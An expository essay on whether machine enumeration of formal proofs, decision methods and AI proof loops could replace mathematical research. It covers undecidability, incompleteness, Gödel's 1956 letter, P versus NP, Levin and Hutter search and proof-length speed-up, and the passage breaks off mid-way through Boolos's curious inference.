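# Whether enumerating conjectures and formal proofs by machine can replace mathematical research

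## Formal proofs and the procedure that lists every theorem

Mathematicians accept a statement when someone has proved it by deriving it in logical steps from statements they already accept. For most of history, a proof was prose meant to convince other mathematicians. Between the 1870s and the 1930s, logicians such as Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert defined a proof exactly, as a string of symbols that obeys fixed rules, so that a machine that understands no mathematics could tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. Such a machine could also go through every possible string of symbols, discard those that are not proofs, and print what the rest prove. Given unlimited time, it would print every theorem that follows from the axioms of mathematics. Whether that list, or a more modern machine that proposes and proves statements without end, could replace mathematical research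 depends a good deal on how the list works.

### A proof in five lines

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms (statements that one may write down without justification) and rules of inference, which allow one to write a new statement given earlier ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must also be a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a given string is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Its last line is a theorem, whether or not it is interesting.

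The logic of "if … then" makes a small example. The letters p, q and r stand for statements, and p→q means "if p, then q". The system has two axioms:

- Axiom 1: p→(q→p)
- Axiom 2: (p→(q→r))→((p→q)→(p→r))

Any formula may replace a letter in an axiom, as long as the same formula replaces that letter everywhere it occurs in the axiom. The only rule is modus ponens, which allows one to write B given the lines A and A→B.

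The statement p→p looks too obvious to need a proof, but it is not an instance of either axiom. Whatever one substitutes into them, the part to the right of the main arrow contains another arrow, and in p→p that part is a single letter. So p→p needs a derivation, and the shortest standard one takes a detour through much longer formulas:

| Line | Formula | Why it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p→(p→p) | Axiom 1, with p for q |
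| 2 | p→((p→p)→p) | Axiom 1, with p→p for q |
| 3 | (p→((p→p)→p))→((p→(p→p))→(p→p)) | Axiom 2, with p→p for q and p for r |
| 4 | (p→(p→p))→(p→p) | Modus ponens on lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | p→p | Modus ponens on lines 1 and 4 |

Line 3 consists of line 2, an arrow, and line 4, so modus ponens yields line 4. Line 4 consists of line 1, an arrow, and p→p, so the same rule yields p→p. Anyone who can compare strings of symbols can check this without knowing what the arrow means. If line 1 were p→(p→q), the check would fail, because Axiom 1 requires the last formula to match the first.

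This derivation appears as *Theorem idALT* in Metamath Proof Explorer, an online library of machine-checked proofs, and it matches the proofs in several logic textbooks step for step. According to the entry, one can replace certain occurrences of p in the first four lines with any other formula and still end at p→p. The theorem p→p therefore has infinitely many proofs.

Someone trying to find these five lines would get no guidance from the rules on choosing the long formula in line 3. Metamath, the project behind the library, explains in its guide for lay readers that the people who wrote the library's proofs chose such substitutions by intelligent guessing and then verified that they worked.

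### From the example to all of mathematics

Implication alone expresses very little. The rest of mathematics requires symbols for "not", "for all", "equals" and "is a member of", together with axioms and rules that govern them. The axioms for "is a member of" concern sets, or collections. One makes any two sets with the same members equal, and another guarantees that an infinite set exists. The axiom of choice allows one to pick a member from each of a family of non-empty sets, even when the family is infinite and there is no rule for picking. The whole system is called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC (ZF without choice). Numbers, functions and surfaces are all defined as sets. For example, 0 is the empty set, and 1 is the set whose only member is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, so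 "theorem of ZFC" comes close to what a working mathematician means by "provable".

Few mathematicians write at this level of detail unaided. A proof assistant is a program in which people write formal proofs and which checks every step. Metamath is the simplest well-known one. Its creator, Norman Megill, wrote in *The Metamath Proof Language* (2014) that the checking program was about 300 lines of code and checked some 18,000 proofs in six seconds. Its library has since grown to more than 41,000 proofs, including those in the annexes where contributors develop side topics. A reader can follow any of them, including the one for 2 + 2 = 4, down to the axioms.

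Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) start from a different foundation, type theory, and let the user write larger steps that the program expands and checks. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reported that Mathlib, Lean's main library, had reached 1.9 million lines since its start in 2017. The older Mizar library stood at 3.7 million. People have used Mathlib to formalise recent research, such as the proof by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao of a conjecture of Katalin Marton in additive combinatorics.

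Each of these programs checks that the lines of a proof lead correctly to the last one, but not whether the last line expresses what its author meant or whether anyone wanted the result.

### The listing procedure

Since checking is mechanical, so is the following:

1. Fix a finite alphabet that suffices to write any proof, with a mark to separate one line from the next. (Infinitely many variables are no obstacle: one writes p, p′, p″ and so on.)
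2. Write out every string over this alphabet in order of length, and alphabetically within each length.
3. Run the proof checker on each string as it comes.
4. If the string is a proof, print its last line. Otherwise discard it.

The procedure eventually prints every theorem of ZFC. By definition, any theorem T has a proof, which is a finite string of, say, n symbols. If the alphabet has k symbols, there are k strings of length one, k² of length two, and so on, so the proof of T comes no later than position k + k² + … + kⁿ. That number may be enormous, but it is finite, and the checker spends a finite time on each string, so the procedure reaches the proof and prints T. It prints only theorems, because the checker accepts only proofs.

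The argument does not show that the procedure is fast. With seven symbols (three letters, the arrow, two brackets and the line separator), the proof of p→p above is 71 characters long, and more than 10⁵⁹ shorter strings come before it. A computer that checked a billion billion strings a second would need over 10⁴¹ seconds to reach it, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The search is this slow partly because it goes through every string in order of length, including meaningless ones. A better program would start from the axioms and apply the rules directly, so it would never write a meaningless string and would reach p→p almost immediately. How much such improvements help in general depends on how fast the number of theorems grows with the length of their proofs.

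### Why waiting never shows that a statement has no proof

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine K "which will find all the provable formulae" of Hilbert's logical calculus, the general logic on which ZFC builds. Listing the provable formulae does not solve the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928. That requires a method for determining whether any given formula is provable.

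K supplies half of such a method. If the formula is provable, K eventually prints it and one can stop. If it is not, K runs forever, and someone watching K can never tell whether the formula has no proof or has one longer than any K has tried so far. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for whether something is a proof, which these systems have, with a test for whether something is a theorem, which systems strong enough for arithmetic usually lack.

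Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no general method can determine in advance whether a statement will ever be listed as a theorem. In its modern form, the core of the argument starts by supposing that a program H could determine, for every program P, whether P eventually stops when its input is its own text. Write a program D that takes the text of P, runs H on it, and does the opposite, so that D loops for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

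Turing's version concerned whether a machine ever prints the symbol 0. For each machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints 0. A general test for provability would therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints 0, which no general method can do.

The same holds for ZFC. When a program stops, the record of its run is finite, and one can turn that record into a ZFC proof that the program stops. If ZFC proves no false statements of this kind, "P stops" is on the list exactly when P stops, so a test for whether a statement is on the list could be used to decide whether a program stops.

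It follows that one cannot compute when to stop waiting for a statement to appear in the list. Suppose a formula gave, from the length of any theorem, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. One could run the listing up to that limit and conclude that a statement that had not appeared by then never would. That would be a decision method, and none exists. So for any limit that can be computed from the length of a statement, there is a theorem whose shortest proof exceeds it.

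### What the list leaves out

Turing also pointed out that if, for every statement, either the statement or its negation were provable, one could run K until one of the two appeared. Some theories have this property. Mojżesz Presburger proved it in 1929 for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski proved it for the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. For these theories, the list can in principle settle every question that can be stated in the theory's language.

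If ZFC is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then some statements in its language can be neither proved nor refuted in it. This follows from the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936. The theorem applies to every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of whole-number arithmetic, and Gödel's method produces one such statement explicitly. By coding formulas and proofs as numbers, Gödel built an arithmetical statement G for which the system proves that G holds if and only if G has no proof in the system. If G had a proof, the system would also prove that G has a proof, and hence prove the negation of G, which would make it inconsistent. So a consistent system has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. A slightly longer argument deals with the negation.

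If ZFC is consistent, there are statements for which the procedure lists neither the statement nor its negation. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes an example based on a Turing machine (an idealised computer whose program is a table of numbered states) that goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The machine runs for ever exactly when ZF is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it runs for ever unless ZF is inconsistent. The same is true of ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice added.

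Such machines have become surprisingly small. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published one with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZF leaves open. They based it on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of having it search directly for a proof of 0 = 1. On 21 October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov reduced the number of states to 215, with a proof formalised in Rocq using the AI model Claude.

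The theorem does not show that a machine must fall short of a mathematician, because provability is always relative to a system. One can take a missing statement as a new axiom, and in the enlarged system it has a one-line proof, though other statements will then be missing. A stronger system may also prove the statement without simply assuming it. *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* (SnO2WMaN, 2025), from a group that formalises logic, reports a proof in Lean 4 that ZFC is consistent, which is possible because Lean's foundation is stronger than ZFC.

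A mathematician who works from ZFC cannot prove any statement that is missing from the list of ZFC's theorems. If the mathematician can do anything more than the procedure, it is to argue for a new axiom, because a list of theorems proved from the old axioms does not contain the reasons for adopting another.

### Four requirements

The list could replace research only if four separate conditions hold. The only one that is a matter of logic is that the list must contain the theorem one wants. It contains everything provable in ZFC, but not statements like G.

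The procedure also has to list the theorem in a reasonable time. The argument from finite strings guarantees only that the procedure will eventually list it, and Church and Turing's result rules out any general method for calculating how long to wait before concluding that a statement is not a theorem. A faster search could help with this requirement but not with the other two.

A person or program then has to recognise which theorems are worth having. The procedure lists p→p, the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and endless variants of both, without ranking them by importance.

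Lastly, having the theorem must serve the purpose for which people do mathematics. An engineer may be satisfied with a formula that a proof checker has verified. Metamath's guide says its readers will be able to confirm that a theorem follows mechanically from the axioms, but that a mathematician's high-level understanding will still take years of study.

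## The view that a mechanical procedure could take over mathematics

Before 1936 nobody knew whether the decision problem had a solution, and several people wrote about what would follow if it did. Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's group at Göttingen, lectured on the problem in 1921. According to Copeland (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Behmann compared a solution to the philosophers' stone. He said it would let mathematicians solve any problem on request and hand the proving of theorems to "mathematical laborers", and that all of mathematics would become "one enormous triviality".

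### Von Neumann and Hardy

In *Zur Hilbertschen Beweistheorie* ("On Hilbert's Proof Theory"), John von Neumann (1927) wrote that if there were a decision method, mathematics "in its current sense would cease to exist". A mechanical rule would replace it, and anyone could use that rule to find out whether a given proposition has a proof. He thought that no such method existed but had no idea how to prove it.

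The number theorist G. H. Hardy drew on von Neumann's account in a 1928 lecture, published the next year as "Mathematical Proof". Hardy did not expect a mechanical system of rules for mathematics to exist and thought this "very fortunate", because if one existed "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, had written much the same in 1927.

Von Neumann and Hardy both held that a decision method would end mathematics, and that mathematics survives because no such method exists. Church and Turing then proved that none exists. But a decision method would not necessarily have ended mathematics, because it could have been too slow to use. Presburger's arithmetic of addition has a decision method, yet Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such method needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of n symbols, where c is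 a fixed positive number.

A decision method would also apply only to propositions that someone supplies. Hardy concludes that solving all mathematical problems would end mathematicians' activities, but this follows only if mathematicians do nothing except settle problems already posed. A decision method would meet the first of the four requirements and would also identify the statements that are not theorems, which the list does not require. It would not necessarily be fast, and it would not pick out the theorems worth having or explain them.

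The claim that the absence of a method protects mathematicians also has a gap. Church and Turing proved that no machine can settle every statement, but a machine might still settle every statement whose proof is short enough for anyone to care about.

### Gödel's letter

Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, a letter of 20 March 1956, asked how fast such a machine could be. Take a formula F of first-order logic (Hilbert's logical calculus) and a whole number n, and ask whether F has a proof that is n symbols long. A machine can always settle this, since there are only finitely many strings of n symbols and it can check them all. Let Ψ(F, n) be the number of steps the machine takes, and let

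φ(n) = max Ψ(F, n), with the maximum taken over all formulas F.

φ(n) is therefore the number of steps in the worst case. (There are infinitely many formulas, but a proof of F contains F as its last line, so the machine can reject any formula longer than n symbols as soon as it has read that far.) Gödel's question was how rapidly φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

Gödel gave the lower bound φ(n) ≥ kn for some constant k. It comes from the halting argument with a time limit added. Suppose a program H could determine, in well under n steps, whether any given program stops within n steps. The program D from the halting argument, run on its own text, could run H and still have enough steps left to do the opposite of what H outputs, so H would be wrong about D. Extending this result from programs to proofs also requires formal proofs, of length roughly proportional to n, that a program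 stops within n steps.

Trying every string gives an upper bound on φ(n). An alphabet of a symbols allows N = aⁿ strings of length n, so φ(n) is at most about N times the time needed to check one string. This leaves a wide range for φ(n), from kn to exponential in n.

Gödel then considered what would follow if φ(n) grew only like kn or kn². Machines could then take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, except choosing the axioms. The undecidability of the decision problem would make no difference in practice, because one could pick n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. For example, suppose k is 1,000 and the proof may run to a million symbols. Then kn² is 10¹⁵ steps, which a machine doing a trillion steps a second completes in about 17 minutes. Trying every million-symbol string over the seven-symbol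 alphabet of the p→p example would take more than 10^845,000 checks.

Gödel thought growth this slow was entirely possible. The undecidability argument seemed to give no lower bound stronger than kn, and growth of kn or kn² would only mean reducing N trials to about log N or (log N)² steps, which happens in other finite problems. For example, to find out whether a number is the remainder of some perfect square on division by a given prime, one can try every candidate or apply the law of quadratic reciprocity repeatedly, with the number of applications roughly proportional to the number of digits. Gödel wondered whether testing for primes allowed a similar reduction. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that it does, with a higher power of log N.

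This is the strongest early form of the claim because it directly addresses the requirement of reasonable time. It is also carefully limited. The exception for axioms covers statements missing from the list of ZFC's theorems, and the restriction to yes-or-no questions means that someone still has to think of the question. A million-symbol proof that arrives after 17 minutes also might not help the person who asked understand why the theorem holds.

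### Why proof search is as hard as any problem in NP

Fifteen years later, computer scientists had the terms to state Gödel's question precisely. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps below some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n¹⁰. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku with grids of any size is the usual example, since checking a completed grid is easy but completing one may be hard. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

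The problem of whether F has a proof of at most n symbols is in NP, because proof checking is fast. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. To see this, start from a result that Stephen Cook published in 1971: satisfiability is NP-complete. In that problem one has a formula S built from letters x₁, …, xₘ with "and", "or" and "not", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes S true. Given S, write down the first-order statement

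(T(a) ∧ ¬T(b)) → ∃y₁ … ∃yₘ S(T(y₁), …, T(yₘ)).

The statement says that if a has the property T and b lacks it, then there are objects y₁ to yₘ for which S holds when each letter xᵢ stands for "yᵢ has T". If some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies S, the statement has a short proof, which uses a for every true letter and b for every false one and checks S piece by piece. If no choice satisfies S, the statement is false in a world that contains only a and b, so it has no proof of any length. A fast test for short proofs is therefore also a fast test for satisfiability.

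It follows that φ(n) stays below some power of n if and only if P = NP. Finding a short proof takes little more computation than deciding whether one exists. One asks whether there is a short proof that begins with a given symbol, fixes the first symbol that works, and continues with the next. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, made the same connection in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. If P = NP, one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Fortnow recalled a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP. The joke was that whoever proved P = NP would collect all seven million.

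Gödel's kn² bound is much stronger than P = NP, though, which would still hold if the running time grew as n¹⁰⁰ or if the constant k were astronomical. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, make the same point about encryption, that a proof that P = NP need not supply a shortcut fast enough to use.

### Where P versus NP stands

As of early December 2026, whether P = NP is an open question. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about how soon a proof will come. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in the autumn, then raised it by a point after Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. A day later, in *HOLY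 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he reported feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advised against expecting AI to settle the matter soon.

The result that had lowered Aaronson's figure bears directly on Gödel's question about how far one can cut brute-force trial. 3-SAT is satisfiability where S is a list of conditions with at most three letters each. Trying every choice for n letters takes 2ⁿ trials, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no method could do better than 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October, without human input, and the proof has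 been formalised in Lean. OpenAI announced a similar result at the same time.

That reduction is real but far from log N, and it has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the faster of the two versions of its algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. The saving also does not automatically carry over to proofs, because translating "F has a proof of n symbols" into 3-SAT can take many more than n letters.

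If P ≠ NP, no machine is fast on every formula, so the machine Gödel defined cannot exist. But φ(n) measures the worst case, and the formulas that make it large may be contrived ones that no mathematician would ask about. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore not show that machines are slow on the questions mathematicians do ask.

### Levin's universal search

One could also run every possible method at once instead of looking for the best one. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to do this for any problem of finding, given x, some y with g(y) = x, where g is a function that one can compute quickly. Proof search is such a problem. Let g(y) be the last line of y if the proof checker accepts y, and let x be the statement one wants to prove. Any y with g(y) = x is then a proof of x.

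The procedure described in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) runs all programs in parallel and uses g to check their outputs. A program that is l bits long receives a fraction 2^-l of the running time. These fractions must not add up to more than 1, and they don't if programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. If a sequence of bits is generated by coin tosses, the chance that it starts with a particular l-bit program is 2^-l. Since at most one program can start the sequence, these chances sum to at most 1.

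Now suppose that some program p of l bits, running alone, would find a proof and check it in t steps. After the whole procedure has run for T steps, p has had 2^-l · T of them. It finishes when 2^-l · T = t, and so at the latest when

T = 2^l · t.

Let p be the best proof-finding program that anyone will ever write. We can write down Levin's procedure today without knowing p, and on every theorem it takes at most 2^l times as long as p. The factor 2^l depends on p but not on the theorem.

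The problem with Levin's procedure is the size of the factor, which for a program p of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text) is 2^1000, or roughly 10^301. If p alone needs one second, the procedure is guaranteed to finish only within about 10^301 seconds. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps a second since the beginning of the universe would have done about 4 × 10³⁵ steps by now, so a program longer than about 118 bits would not yet have run for a single step. Plain listing is in effect the special case where the successful program contains the proof. The 71 characters of the p→p proof come to about 200 bits, and 2^200 is about 10⁶⁰, in line with the number of strings that the listing has to go through.

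This is a worst-case guarantee, and some shorter program might finish sooner. Hutter notes that people have applied Levin search successfully when they used it with care. But it meets the requirement of reasonable time only if one ignores constants.

### Hutter's algorithm

Marcus Hutter's own algorithm removes the multiplying factor, and it does so by enumerating proofs. It starts from an exact specification of a problem, for instance a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

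- Process A, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in a formal system. It collects those whose last line states that some program p computes the same function as the specification, within a time bound t(x) for each input x.
- Process B, with another 10%, calculates these time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the smallest one.
- Process C, with the remaining 80%, runs the currently best program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever B has found a better one.

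For any program p that provably solves the problem within the bound t(x), Hutter proves that the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 arises because C gets only four fifths of the time and its doubling schedule can waste a factor of four. The cost of finding p and the proof about it sits in c, which the algorithm pays once for each input, however large the input is.

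Hutter's algorithm, published in 2002, can be applied to Gödel's problem by using as its specification the slow program that tries every string of n symbols. If any program solves the problem in kn² steps, and the formal system contains a proof that it does, then Hutter's algorithm solves it in about 5kn² steps plus a constant, and is therefore the machine Gödel asked about.

Hutter's algorithm is unusable in practice because the constant c in its running time is roughly 40 · 2^(l+1) · l², where l is the length in bits of the proof that the program p is correct and fast. For l = 1,000, c is more than 10^308 steps, and a real proof of this kind would be much longer. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and presents the paper partly as a warning about notation that hides constants. In the earlier version, *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, Hutter suggested that replacing brute-force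 enumeration with better theorem provers might shrink the bounds.

Hutter also writes that the theorem is no help at all with poorly specified problems. The optimality result does not apply to finding a theorem worth having, because that task, unlike finding a proof of a given statement, has no exact specification, or at least none that people agree on.

### Mathematicians as finite searchers

Another argument starts from mathematicians rather than machines. Mathematicians have finite brains and work for finite times. Every proof they have published is a finite text, and if it is correct, one can in principle turn it into a formal proof that appears somewhere on the list. So whatever mathematicians do to find proofs is a search that ends after a limited amount of work.

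A rough calculation shows how limited the listing procedure is. Suppose a million mathematicians have each worked for 100,000 hours, and a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second (estimates differ by several orders of magnitude). All existing mathematics then took less than 10³⁰ operations. With that many operations, the listing procedure would not reach p→p. Some way of finding the theorems mathematicians have proved therefore takes far fewer operations than enumeration, and P ≠ NP cannot rule out such a method, since it applies to brains too if they compute.

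If a program can reproduce what a brain does, the argument covers all four requirements, because mathematicians also judge which theorems matter and come to understand them. No other argument here covers all four, but this one does not supply the program. Levin's procedure runs a simulated mathematician among its programs, but if that program takes a billion bits to write down, it gets one part in 2^1,000,000,000 of the running time.

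The calculation is also subject to a selection effect. It rests on theorems that people managed to prove, so it is weak evidence about whether a search that takes little computation could settle the problems that everyone has failed to solve.

One might object that mathematicians can see the truth of statements their axioms do not prove. Turing discussed a related point around 1940, in a letter to the mathematician Max Newman that Copeland quotes. He agreed that truth differs from provability on any one machine, but wrote that different machines allow different sets of proofs, and that by choosing a suitable machine "one can approximate 'truth' by 'provability' better". On this view, mathematicians who adopt a new axiom are moving from one machine to another. This leaves open whether a machine could also make that choice well, a question Gödel set aside in his letter.

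*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* gives an argument against this view. It treats finding proofs as the problem of deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms, measures the difficulty by that problem's computational complexity in the general case, and concludes that finding proofs will remain hard for automated systems, as it is for people. The argument depends mostly on the step from the general case to the cases mathematicians care about. Even if that step holds, machines and people would face the same obstacle, which gives no reason to think people will keep an advantage. By November 2026 Fortnow, who had worked on P versus NP for decades, was writing that AI models find the proofs themselves and that fewer and fewer real-world problems still need P = NP.

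### A loop that feeds itself

According to *Mathematics and AI*, a page on the University of Oxford's computer science site, the AI results of 2026 have brought on the biggest crisis in mathematics since the end of Hilbert's programme. The claim that a mechanical procedure could take over mathematics now relies on a closed loop rather than a list or a decision method. In this loop, one program proposes a statement, another searches for a formal proof, and a proof assistant checks the result. If the proof passes, the statement goes into a library where later proofs can cite it in one line. The successes and failures serve as training data for the next round.

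The library also shortens proofs. Suppose a first theorem takes ten lines, and each later one also takes ten lines and cites the one before it twice, with different substitutions. Fifty theorems then take 500 lines. Without the library, each citation must be replaced by a full proof, and the last theorem alone takes more than 5 × 10¹⁵ lines. Gödel's n, the length of the proof one is looking for, therefore depends on what is already in the library, and a loop that chooses its lemmas well can reach theorems that no search from the bare axioms would.

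An essay in Boston Review describes an argument that has circulated among mathematicians: people said AI could never solve Go, AlphaZero solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, and so AI will "solve" mathematics. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. The analogy holds for proving a single statement with a proof checker, because a proof either passes or fails, as a game of Go is won or lost, and a program can practise indefinitely.

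A mechanical procedure breaks down at choosing which statements to prove, because a library of theorems has no final score like the one in Go. A program rewarded for each new theorem can fill its library with (p→p)→(p→p) and similar formulas without ever failing a check. The usual remedy is for people to set the target. In November 2026 the company Brilliant put AI agents to work on P versus NP in public, with Lean checking every claim. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports the counts in the title as they stood after about twenty hours, and argues that none of them shows the problem to be any closer to an answer.

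## The view that there are too many theorems to list

A program that starts from the axioms and writes only valid steps reaches p→p almost at once, and a loop that adds checked lemmas to a library can run indefinitely. How far either gets depends on how many theorems there are. Since the 1950s, researchers in automated proof have argued that the number of theorems grows so fast that almost nothing a machine lists in a practical amount of time will be mathematics anyone wanted.

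### Two statements and five rounds

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show how fast the number of theorems grows with what they call the "silliest example". It starts with k proved statements. Each round uses "and" to join every ordered pair of statements from the previous round, including pairs of a statement with itself. Each result is a theorem because it follows from two proved statements in one step. The first round produces k² theorems, the second k⁴, and the jth k^(2^j).

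With k = 2 and the statements A and B, the first round gives A∧A, A∧B, B∧A and B∧B. The second gives 16 statements, the third 256 and the fourth 65,536. The fifth gives 4,294,967,296, each 32 letters long. The ninth would give about 10¹⁵⁴, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰.

The output is dull. Of the 4.3 billion statements from round five, one is equivalent to A, one to B, and the other 4,294,967,294 to "A and B".

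Logical equivalence is the wrong test for removing repetitions from the program's list. Any two theorems of a system are provably equivalent, because each is provable outright, so a program that kept one theorem from each group of equivalents would keep only one theorem. It needs a different test, such as whether a statement follows easily from those already on the list. Deciding what counts as "easily" is partly a judgment about which theorems are worth keeping.

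The example measures growth by rounds, but for a search, the number of lines in a proof is a more useful measure. Suppose a proof starts with two lines, and each new line joins any two earlier lines, in either order, or joins one line to itself. There are then 2² choices for the first new line, 3² for the second, and so on. This gives (11!)², or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵, different proofs with ten new lines, and about 2.6 × 10³⁹ with twenty. A computer that wrote a billion billion proofs a second would finish those with ten new lines in two milliseconds, but those with twenty would take some 6,000 times the age of the universe. Real systems have more rules than this one, so the number of possible proofs grows faster.

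Neither people nor machines can list every theorem. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore suggest that humans will always have unexplored directions, however much mathematics AI systems do. The counting argument does show that nobody will run out of theorems, but the remaining ones may not be worth proving, and most of them will resemble the output of round five.

### The British Museum algorithm

In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made an early estimate of how much work it would take to prove a real set of theorems by listing. The set was the sixty or so theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The paper compared the Logic Theorist, a program that searched selectively, with a procedure that used no selection. Newell,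 Shaw and Simon called this procedure the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys at typewriters who would eventually reproduce every book in the museum.

The algorithm counts each axiom as a one-step proof. It builds n-step proofs from shorter ones by making every permitted substitution and application of modus ponens, and it compares each result with the theorem to be proved. Newell, Shaw and Simon found that the first thousand or so theorems on this list would include only six from the chapter. Their best guess was that all the chapter's theorems might appear within the first hundred million. The algorithm also has to compare each new expression with the earlier ones to remove duplicates, so the time grows with the square of the number of expressions. They estimated that the chapter would take hundreds of thousands of years at that rate.

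The figure is easy to reproduce. A hundred million expressions make about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and comparing them at a thousand a second would take about 160,000 years. The figure is out of date, because a computer making a billion billion comparisons a second would need about five milliseconds, and modern programs find duplicates without comparing every pair. The chapter was also an easy case, since its theorems involve only "not", "or", "and" and "if … then", and one can settle any such statement by trying every combination of true and false.

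The growth rate matters more than the 1957 figure. A machine that runs a billion billion steps a second is 10¹⁵ times faster than one that runs a thousand. In the joining example above, if the slower machine could list every ten-line proof, the faster one could list every sixteen-line proof in the same time.

### Speed-up

The theorems counted so far fill the list because there are so many short proofs. Others come late because even their shortest proofs are enormous, although they have short proofs in a stronger system. Gödel pointed this out in 1936. First-order arithmetic makes general claims about numbers, second-order arithmetic also about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic also about sets of such sets, and so on. As Ketland (2005) states the result in *Some more curious inferences*, for any function g that a program can compute, however fast it grows, infinitely many formulas have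 a shortest proof longer than g(l) in arithmetic of one order, where l is the length of their shortest proof one order up. Gödel gave no proof, and Buss (1994) supplied the first publicly known one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a related theorem with a short argument, which shows why a new axiom can shorten proofs so much:

1. Take a system T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and a statement A that T neither proves nor refutes. Let T+A be T with A as an extra axiom.
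2. For any formula F, the statement "A or F" has a very short proof in T+A. One writes down A and adds "or F".
3. Suppose that a computable function g gave, from the length of a proof in T+A, an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof in T of the same statement, if T has one. One could then go through all of T's proofs up to that limit and find out whether T proves "A or F".
4. T proves "A or F" exactly when T with "not A" as an extra axiom proves F. So one could find out, for any F, whether T with "not A" proves it.
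5. T with "not A" is consistent and contains arithmetic, so by Church and Turing's result no method can do that. Hence there is no such g.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of this theorem. The statements "A or F" are contrived, like Gödel's G, so the theorem gives no reason to think that it affects any problem mathematicians are working on.

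Proof length can also differ between systems of equal strength. Presburger's arithmetic of addition has more than one natural set of axioms that yields the same theorems. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) gives a sequence of statements, numbered by i, that have proofs shorter than some fixed power of i from one set, but whose shortest proofs from another have length at least 2^(2^(i^ε)) for some constant ε above zero. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) likewise treats proof length as depending on how one presents a theory as well as on its strength. A theorem may therefore come early in one list and unreachably late in another list of the same theorems.

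### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a concrete case that is short enough to follow by hand. With the ordinary notation for adding one, the five premises are:

1. f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
2. f(1, x+1) = f(1, x) + 2 for every x.
3. f(n+1, x+1) = f(n, f(n+1, x)) for every n and x.
4. The number 1 has the property D.
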